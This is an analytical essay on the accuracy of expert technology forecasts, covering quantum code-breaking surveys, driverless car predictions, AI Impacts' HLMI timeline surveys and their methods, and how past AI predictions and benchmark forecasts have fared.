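In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed specialists almost every year for the Global Risk Institute about when someone will build one. They ask how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to crack a standard 2,048-bit encryption key within 24 hours.

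The 26 respondents to the latest survey, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani), put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The experts chose from bands of probability, such as 30–70%, so the lower figure averages the bottoms of the bands and the higher figure averages the tops. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave 19–34% within ten years. The top figure in 2023 was 31%.

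Part of the latest increase comes from a later deadline, because "within ten years" meant by 2034 in one survey and by 2035 in the next. The latest averages rise by four or five percentage points per year between years ten and fifteen, so the extra year probably accounts for about half of the rise in the lower figure and under a third of the rise in the higher one.

Marin Ivezic's review, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), attributes the increase to new results. In 2019 researchers thought that cracking the key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 a better method had cut that estimate to under a million. More papers appeared shortly after the survey closed, and one put the requirement under 100,000 on aggressive assumptions.

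Ivezic, a security consultant who promotes his own measure of progress, also objects that the panel is too small. It shrank from 37 people in 2023 to 32 and then 26, none of them based in China. He argues that two or three people changing bands could produce a dramatic shift. This seems exaggerated, because one person moving up from the band below 30% to the 30–70% band adds only about 1.5 points to the higher average, which rose by 15 points. But a change in who answered could still explain much of the rise. The Global Risk Institute's full *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca also co-founded evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum computers.

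The answers haven't moved steadily in one direction. Ivezic notes that the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than later ones did. Mosca and Piani blame the drop on the pandemic, when investors became more cautious and some research paused. None of the ten-year forecasts will come due before 2029, so nobody can yet tell which panel was closest.

The experts also disagree widely. In the latest survey, seven of the 26 put the ten-year chance at 5% or less, while six put it above 70%. They disagree this much about a machine that is exactly defined and whose size can be calculated, although the calculated size fell twentyfold in six years. HLMI is defined more loosely, and nobody can calculate what it requires.

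### Driverless cars

The modern effort to build driverless cars started with a desert race that the US military's research agency held in 2004. No vehicle got further than about seven miles. Google began its own project in 2009, and by 2012 its cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. That year Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021. The same year, Tesla head Elon Musk said one of the company's cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

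Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. This was three years later than Brin had predicted, and the service covered only one small area. The company that Ford had funded to develop its system closed in 2022. Tesla did not start its robotaxi service until 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each. In 2026 people can ride in driverless taxis in parts of several American and Chinese cities, but almost all new cars still need a human driver.

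These forecasters were executives with products to sell, their dates were partly targets, and people remember the dates because they were wrong. The forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence about expert judgement than the wind surveys. Still, Brin's fleet worked most of the time, and he knew more about it than almost any outsider. The delay came from making the cars safe in rare situations they had not yet encountered.

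### Whether costs and first systems really differ

| Technology | Age when forecast | Forecasters | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind costs | About 35 years | Panel of wind specialists, 2015 | 5 years so far | Smaller fall, even in the low-cost case | Down 28–36% | Too pessimistic |
| Offshore wind costs | 24 years | The same panel | 5 years so far | Smaller fall, even in the low-cost case | Down 28–49% | Too pessimistic |
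| Six energy technologies | About 20 years to a century | Panels, 2007–2016 | Up to 10 years | Median cost in 2019 | Lower than forecast in five of six | Mostly too pessimistic |
| Fusion demonstration | About 25 years | US planners, 1976 | 14 years or more | 1990 to never, depending on money | Not built; money not spent | Cannot be scored |
| Fusion, later dates | About 35–70 years | Authors of 45 publications | About 8–80 years | A wide range of dates | No plant by 2026 | Too optimistic where a definite date has passed |
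| Quantum code-breaking | 31 years since Shor's method | 26 specialists, 2025 | 10 years | 28–49% | Unknown until 2035 | Not yet known |
| Driverless cars | 8–15 years since the first race | Company heads | 1–5 years | In use by 2017–2021 | Limited taxi service from 2020 | Too optimistic |

A plausible reason for the difference is that a big saving on a wind turbine's blades lowers its total cost even if the tower gets no cheaper, while a first working system has to wait for its slowest essential part. Suppose a machine needs five new components, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2035. The engineers responsible for each one can correctly say that theirs will probably be ready, but the chance that all five will be is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecast based on when the typical component will be ready will therefore usually be too early.

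However, these cases can't establish the pattern. If each of Meng and colleagues' six technologies had been equally likely to beat or miss its forecast, at least five would have ended up cheaper than forecast about 11% of the time. The six also weren't independent, because most belonged to one industry that governments were supporting in the same decade. The pattern also has exceptions, because nuclear power cost far more than forecasters expected, and green hydrogen and carbon capture progressed less than participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected. The only records of forecasts for first systems are for fusion and driverless cars, which are both famous for being late. Fye and Mullins found no such tendency towards lateness in their much larger collections.

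Some technologies have arrived sooner than even the people closest to them expected. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, a pioneer of splitting atoms, said that anyone who expected useful power from it was "talking moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor nine years later. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in December 1903. These cases show that a leading specialist can be far too pessimistic about something nearly within reach. They don't show how often this happens, because writers are less likely to retell stories of forecasts that proved accurate.

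HLMI is closer to the first working systems. It requires machines that can do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the last one. An AI researcher who has seen models master many kinds of work may base a forecast on the typical task and predict HLMI too early, as Brin did with self-driving cars when his could already handle most roads. Transformative AI might arrive before machines can do every task.

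AI also has features of the technologies whose costs fell faster than expected. Companies train new models every few months and have so far raised the money to do it, whereas fusion researchers may wait decades for the next large machine. Experts could be too pessimistic about HLMI, as they were about wind, if the remaining obstacles mainly require cheaper computing and steady improvement, but they could be decades too optimistic if one essential ability turns out to be much harder than the rest. The record of other young technologies doesn't show which of these to expect, so a forecaster who relies on it has reason to widen the experts' ranges but not to move their dates earlier or later.

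## How surveys turn expert opinion into a date

The longest-running series of expert AI timelines comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and each survey produced a year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of being feasible. Grace and her colleagues calculate that year from hundreds or thousands of answers. Some of their choices about how to ask the questions and calculate the year move it by decades, while others hardly affect it.

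### The invitation and the questions

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). They found about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In a trial, people offered $50 responded more often than people who weren't, so the researchers offered it to everyone. In total, 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those with a working address.

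Each person received a random subset of the questions. The HLMI question went to 1,714 people, and the question about full automation of labour went to 774.

Each respondent gives three points on a curve that shows how their probability of HLMI rises over time. Half the respondents estimate the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones, the longest period is 50 years. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that they could compare results.

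The answers need some cleaning. A few respondents wrote a calendar year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, such as "10", which is easy to correct. Others wrote "never" or "infinity", and the researchers entered these as 100 million years. Another 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time on at least one question. The researchers deleted those answers because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty, so the probability cannot fall.

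### From three points to a headline year

The researchers then fit a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers determine how soon and how steeply it rises. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points exactly, so a computer picks the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between its probabilities and the respondent's.

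Next, for each future year, they average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

That year can differ from the typical respondent's own 50% date. Suppose only three people had answered.

| Chance of HLMI by | Gita | Hugo | Irene | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 2040 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 37% | 50% |
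| 2050 | 70% | 80% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 2110 | 95% | 100% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Gita's 50% date is 2030, Hugo's is 2040 and Irene's is 2110, so the median date is 2040. The average curve doesn't reach 50% until 2050, because Irene's zeros pull it down and Gita's curve rises too slowly to make up for them. Averaging the three dates instead would give 2060.

Averaging dates does not work in practice because some people answer "never". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and found that the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

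The researchers could also take the median probability for each year. In the example, the resulting curve reaches 50% in 2040, Hugo's date. It makes the group look more certain, since it climbs from 10% to 70% between 2030 and 2050 while the average climbs only from 20% to 50%. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers to all six questions he plotted. He used the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. The average suits a reader who thinks any of the three people could be right and can't tell which, while the median suits one who suspects that the people at the extremes haven't thought very hard.

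### Which choices matter

The curve fitting looks like the weakest step, and for individual respondents it often is. One person thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, and the gamma curve gave it 99.98%, which shrinks her one-in-ten doubt to one in several thousand. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he switched to flexible curves that pass through all three points, the group's result barely moved. He admits that he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable. (The flexible curves come from his own commercial software, so he had no obvious motive to play down the difference.)

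His choice of which answers to include mattered much more. He regards HLMI and full automation of labour as two wordings of one question, so he combined the answers to both with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation alone, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
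| Both together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for full automation, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's table.)

The combined 50% date is 26 years later than the 50% date for HLMI alone. Nearly all of that difference comes from adding the answers about full automation, since his method and the original method give very similar 50% dates when applied to each question separately.

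Adamczewski combined the questions because readers mostly hear about the earlier date. He checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation. A combined figure stops people from picking the date they like, but it also hides the conflict between the two sets of answers, which readers need to see to judge how far to trust the survey.

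A single date also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. They seem unaware of this disagreement, because when Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot". The published charts can add to the confusion, because the narrow band around the average curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. With enough respondents, that band would be narrow even if half of them said 2030 and the other half said 2130.

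### The dates so far

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059, later 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the 2022 date as 2059, and small changes to the code and the data cleaning later made it 2060. The latest survey took place in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which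 left 1,580. (AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own survey a year earlier was larger.)

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the latest, partly because time passed. From 2016 to 2022 the wait shrank by eight years while six years went by, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. The big change came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. Grace and colleagues invited people from four extra venues in 2023, but this doesn't explain the change, because authors from the original two venues gave very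 similar answers to the rest.

Oddly, the forecasts for narrower tasks hardly moved in the same period. Dates for the 32 tasks that both surveys covered, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. The date for full automation is also unstable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date barely changed.

The shape of the average curve explains some of this instability. Under the original method, the chance of full automation rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, about half a percentage point per year, and takes another seven centuries to reach 80%. The curve must be fairly flat near 50%, so if respondents raised their probabilities by five points, the headline date would probably be at least ten years earlier.

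### Tasks and occupations

In the 2024 survey, the 50% dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 56 years apart. This gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they can presumably do every job. The unprocessed answers from 2023 are even further apart. According to Adamczewski, the median chance within twenty years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered each question should have held much the same opinions.

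Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the other group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. Respondents may also have imagined physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have taken full automation to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, although Grace and colleagues had told them to ignore adoption.

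The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Anyone who has just pictured a surgeon at work has fresh reasons to doubt that machines will soon do everything. Tetlock's experts made the opposite error when they read detailed storylines about the breakup of Canada and found each one plausible. (The respondents' most popular choice for the last occupation was computing and mathematics, with 91 votes, well ahead of healthcare practitioners with 56. Many AI researchers apparently expect work like their own to hold out longest.)

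Answers to another question give some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance AI had covered in their own area since they started working in it. If AI had covered a fifth of the distance in a respondent's five years there, and none before, the rest would take another 20 years at the same rate. When the researchers extended these rates, the median area reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This support is weak because HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, and the 19-year figure is for the median area.

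The forecasts for single tasks don't fit the HLMI date perfectly either. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to outdo people at every task. The two forecasts could be consistent, since human mathematicians hardly ever solve such problems, but more likely the respondents never compared them.

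### Years and probabilities

HLMI and full automation have different definitions, but wording also affects forecasts when the definition stays the same. In 2023, respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of twenty years from then, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within twenty years gave a median of 30%. In the 2016 survey, the median answer to the first kind of question was 40 years, and the median chance given for HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

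These answers contradict each other. Someone who thinks the probability reaches 50% after twenty years should answer "20 years" to one question and "50%" to the other. About half the people who named a year said twenty years or less, so about half of those who gave a probability for twenty years should have said 50% or more, but most gave much lower figures.

After curve fitting, the people who named years put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The headline estimate of 2047 therefore combines answers from two groups who differ only in which form of the question they received.

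The most likely explanation is that most respondents have no settled probability curve, so they make up an answer when asked, and the numbers on the form influence it. For example, someone asked for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely must imagine that it will eventually arrive, while someone asked for its chance within ten years can write 0%. Adamczewski accepts that "purists" might call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable, but he thinks combining the answers is still necessary to get a usable result. Grace and colleagues concede that if wording matters this much, even the combined answer to any one question isn't an accurate guide. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

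Surveying more people would not solve this, because averaging cancels out mistakes that go in different directions, and the wording pushes nearly everyone the same way. If AI Impacts surveyed ten times as many researchers, it would get a more precise average for each of the two sets of answers, but the two sets would still be incompatible.

Comparisons between surveys are safer, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Even the later of the two dates in 2023 was 34 years ahead, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022, so the move towards earlier dates doesn't depend on the form of the question. The size of the move is less certain, because the effect of the wording varies between surveys. The gap between HLMI and full automation has ranged from 56 to 104 years.

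The surveys are thus good evidence that many AI researchers take HLMI within a few decades seriously, and poor evidence for any particular year.

### Replies to the critics

Critics have mostly objected to who answers the surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that a 15% response rate is about normal. One review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people is only about 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, got 4%.

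The researchers deliberately showed each question to only a fraction of the 2,778 respondents, so most questions received far fewer answers than that. Some critics thought the low counts meant that many respondents had skipped questions, but on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey reached the end.

Other critics suspected that people who worry about AI were more willing to take part. AI Impacts points out that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and leaving out everyone who had given the subject even a moderate amount of thought did not change the median estimate of extinction risk. In response to the suspicion that AI Impacts wants to please its funders, Grace says that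 money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of it goes to paying respondents, which makes the sample less biased.

These are good replies, but several defend the survey's figures on extinction risk and say little about its dates. For the dates, the most useful check is where respondents studied. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A fully representative sample would therefore give a slightly earlier date. Even if nearly everyone invited had studied in Asia, the correction would be at most about 0.16 × 11 years, or less than two years. Asking for years instead of probabilities makes a difference of 17 years, so the known problems with the sample are small compared with those in the questions, though people who didn't answer could still differ in ways that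 nobody measured.

Some critics say that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. AI Impacts replies that every AI policy already relies on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. It also acknowledges that the forecasts are rough estimates. This is a reasonable case for surveying AI researchers, but it doesn't justify quoting their answers to the nearest year.

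### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts defines an expert as someone who has recently published at one of six leading venues. Anyone can check this rule, but it misses many of the people closest to the newest systems. According to Portfolio, the researchers think their sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

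Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and at universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research, which might speed up progress until it became explosive. Of the 25, 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers.

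A survey with more company staff would therefore probably give earlier dates, although 25 interviews are too few to estimate how much earlier. It isn't clear that those dates would be more accurate. Company researchers see new models first, but people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join such companies, and many of them stand to gain if investors expect it too. But 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research systems to themselves. If they are right, academics will judge the technology from more and more outdated examples.

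The Forecasting Research Institute draws on a wider range of people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, and also surveys the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The organisers of a standing panel can follow the same people over time, whereas in the AI Impacts surveys a new date may partly reflect a new set of respondents. LEAP also includes many short-range questions whose answers can soon be scored. Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

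In June 2026, the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought that only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is 50% likely is around 2057.

LEAP's definition of AGI is stricter than most people's, but in some ways easier to meet than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and lets the system cost more than human labour. Even so, the panel's date is eight years later than the 2042 date from the latest AI Impacts survey, or about fifteen years later without the condition, even though the panel had seen more than a year of further progress.

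Some of this difference may come from other parts of the definition. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercial system to exist, while HLMI only has to be feasible, and it may take time for most of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived. The rest presumably comes from which experts were chosen and how they were asked. To separate those two causes, someone would have to ask the same people both questions.

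Reporting can also change what a survey answer appears to mean. For one LEAP question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The institute presented the results as the probabilities that experts gave to the three scenarios, and critics objected that these are different quantities. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. She would then answer 25% for rapid progress, although she gives it no chance. Her answer is guaranteed to equal her probability only if she expects everyone on the panel to agree about what happened. For the AGI question, experts instead give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which avoids this confusion.

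## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Most of the dates that surveys give for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are decades away, so nobody can score them yet. But people have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and many of their dates have passed. Forecasters have also made many smaller predictions about exams, games and robots that have since been checked. They have mostly underestimated AI on written tests, but they overestimated it on several games and physical tasks.

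### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would be able to fool 30% of its questioners into thinking it was human after five minutes of typed conversation. No program could do that in 2000, but language models could about 25 years later. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That ability is close to the modern definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and machines did not have it by 1985.

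People retell these predictions because they failed, and they may not have been typical. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie polled several dozen computer scientists. Most of them seem not to have expected human-level AI by 2014, which was correct, but hardly anyone quotes their forecasts.

In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to cover the whole record with a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and had to decide whether a phrase like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. For predictions of only partial AI, or of AI far beyond human level, he used the date unchanged.

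The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Predictors most often expected AI in 16 to 25 years. That range accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Cynics say researchers like this range because it makes their work sound important but lets them retire before anyone can prove them wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

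Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and the same as 15 older predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert, but did have one for how each person had arrived at a prediction. One of the eight options in that column was "expert authority", which covered both experts who relied on their own intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the same as the number of supposed experts, which suggests that everyone with the label had been counted as an expert.

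An AI researcher who explained his reasoning therefore counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on one occasion but not another. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the column meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

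Armstrong then worked out new figures for groups based on what people actually did.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. The exact percentages don't mean much because the data are, in Armstrong's words, "incredibly sparse". They also can't show which group was most accurate, since nobody had built human-level AI.

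The faulty column doesn't affect the findings that predicted dates vary widely, that dates one or two decades ahead are popular, or that newer predictions resemble failed ones. But the resemblance is weak evidence. Every prediction whose date had passed by 2012 had failed, and many of those had been made twenty years ahead. A prediction made in 2010 for 2030 is also twenty years ahead, whether or not it comes true.

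Sarma and colleagues quote the original finding about experts and non-experts in their 2026 review for RAND, ten years after the correction, without mentioning that it was wrong. They also repeat the finding about predictions 15 to 25 years ahead, but warn that the dataset is small.

### The 32 milestones from 2016

Predictions of narrower achievements are easier to check. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016 when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. Between 24 and 52 people forecast each task.

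Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since the definition gave laboratories a year to do the work, he used the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years. Their probabilities implied that about 9 milestones would be met, and he judged that 10 had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. The score got worse when he shifted all the forecasts either later or sooner by a factor of 1.5. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well, and that people should be slightly more willing to trust their other dates.

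Levermore's scoring method was rough. Each forecast gave the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and he used the probability for the latest of those years that had passed. For example, if the experts gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted their forecast for year five and a half as 10%, although they must have meant something higher. Levermore himself thought this was unfair to the experts. A simple alternative is to draw a straight line between the stated points, which gives about 24% in this example.

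He also acknowledged that his judgements about which tasks AI had achieved were open to dispute, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Three months after ChatGPT came out, he decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get a high mark, or translate as well as someone fluent in both languages but untrained in translation. Another grader could easily have counted both as achieved. The table shows how much the results depend on these choices.

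| Experts' dates | Levermore's score | With straight lines | With straight lines, counting the essay and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The experts' own dates are the most accurate every time, but by a much smaller margin than Levermore found. When two judgements are changed, the experts' dates are hardly more accurate than dates 1.5 times sooner.

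The score isn't impressive either, since a forecast of 28% for each of the 32 milestones would also have scored 0.22. The experts were right about how many milestones AI would reach, but much less accurate about which ones.

| | Levermore judged it achieved | Levermore judged it not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts' 50% date had passed** | Sort objects into unfamiliar categories; learn to sort long lists of numbers; answer simple factual questions; win at poker | Beat the best StarCraft players; beat the best Angry Birds players; learn Atari games in 20 minutes; fold laundry |
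| **Experts' 50% date was still to come** | Show a filmed scene from a new angle; transcribe speech; write simple Python code; answer open-ended questions; answer questions with no definite answer; explain its own moves in a game | 18 other tasks |

All four late milestones involve games or robots. The six early ones mostly involve language, code, or speech and video processing. The experts were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about most of the rest, but their total was accurate because the two errors happened to cancel out.

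To test whether the experts at least knew which tasks would come first, Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. His single shuffle scored 0.31, while the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. That average is still worse than the experts' score of 0.21, so they knew something about the order, though less than his one shuffle suggests.

He also had to leave out the half of the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods, because even the shortest period, ten years, hadn't ended. They were more pessimistic than the other half about some tasks, as they were about HLMI. They gave AI a 27.5% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while the other half put the chance at 50%.

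The ten-year forecasts ended in mid-2026. In Levermore's table, 28 of the 32 milestones were given at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers from both halves of the sample, only 20 were, so the number of milestones that should have been reached by now depends on whose answers one uses. Many of the milestones need careful judgement to tell whether AI has reached them, but a few are easy. AI can certainly write a good history essay, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by about 2026.

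The experts' clearest error was about the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. They gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best human entrants by about 2050, and a 10% chance by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human had scored 90. DeepSeek tested the model itself and didn't hold it to the students' time limit, but the result still came about 25 years before the experts' 50% date.

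### Predicting test scores

Researchers usually measure progress in AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Benchmark scores are well suited to forecasting because they are numerical and forecasters can often check their predictions within a year or two.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was about 13%, but a Google model reached 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected about 57%, but the best model got 67.5%. Progress was slower than they predicted on a benchmark of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberately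 misleading pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022, so many participants could have seen the surprising MATH result before they finalized their forecasts. They still underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
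| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

If the four results in the table had been yes-or-no questions, the experts would have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than always saying 50%. But the four errors are closely related, because language models improved much faster than expected between 2022 and 2025, which raised all four results. Misjudging that one development was enough to get all four wrong.

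The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions. This could be because they understood AI better or because they expected more progress in technology generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the tournament's climate technology questions suggest that the second explanation deserves some weight.

| | Experts' median forecast for 2024 | Superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 | Actual figure |
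|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were too optimistic about both climate technologies, and the experts were even more so. On carbon capture, the superforecasters were wrong by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The climate experts and AI experts were mostly different people, so this doesn't prove that the AI experts were merely lucky. But the AI experts' better results on four closely related questions are weak evidence that they knew more.

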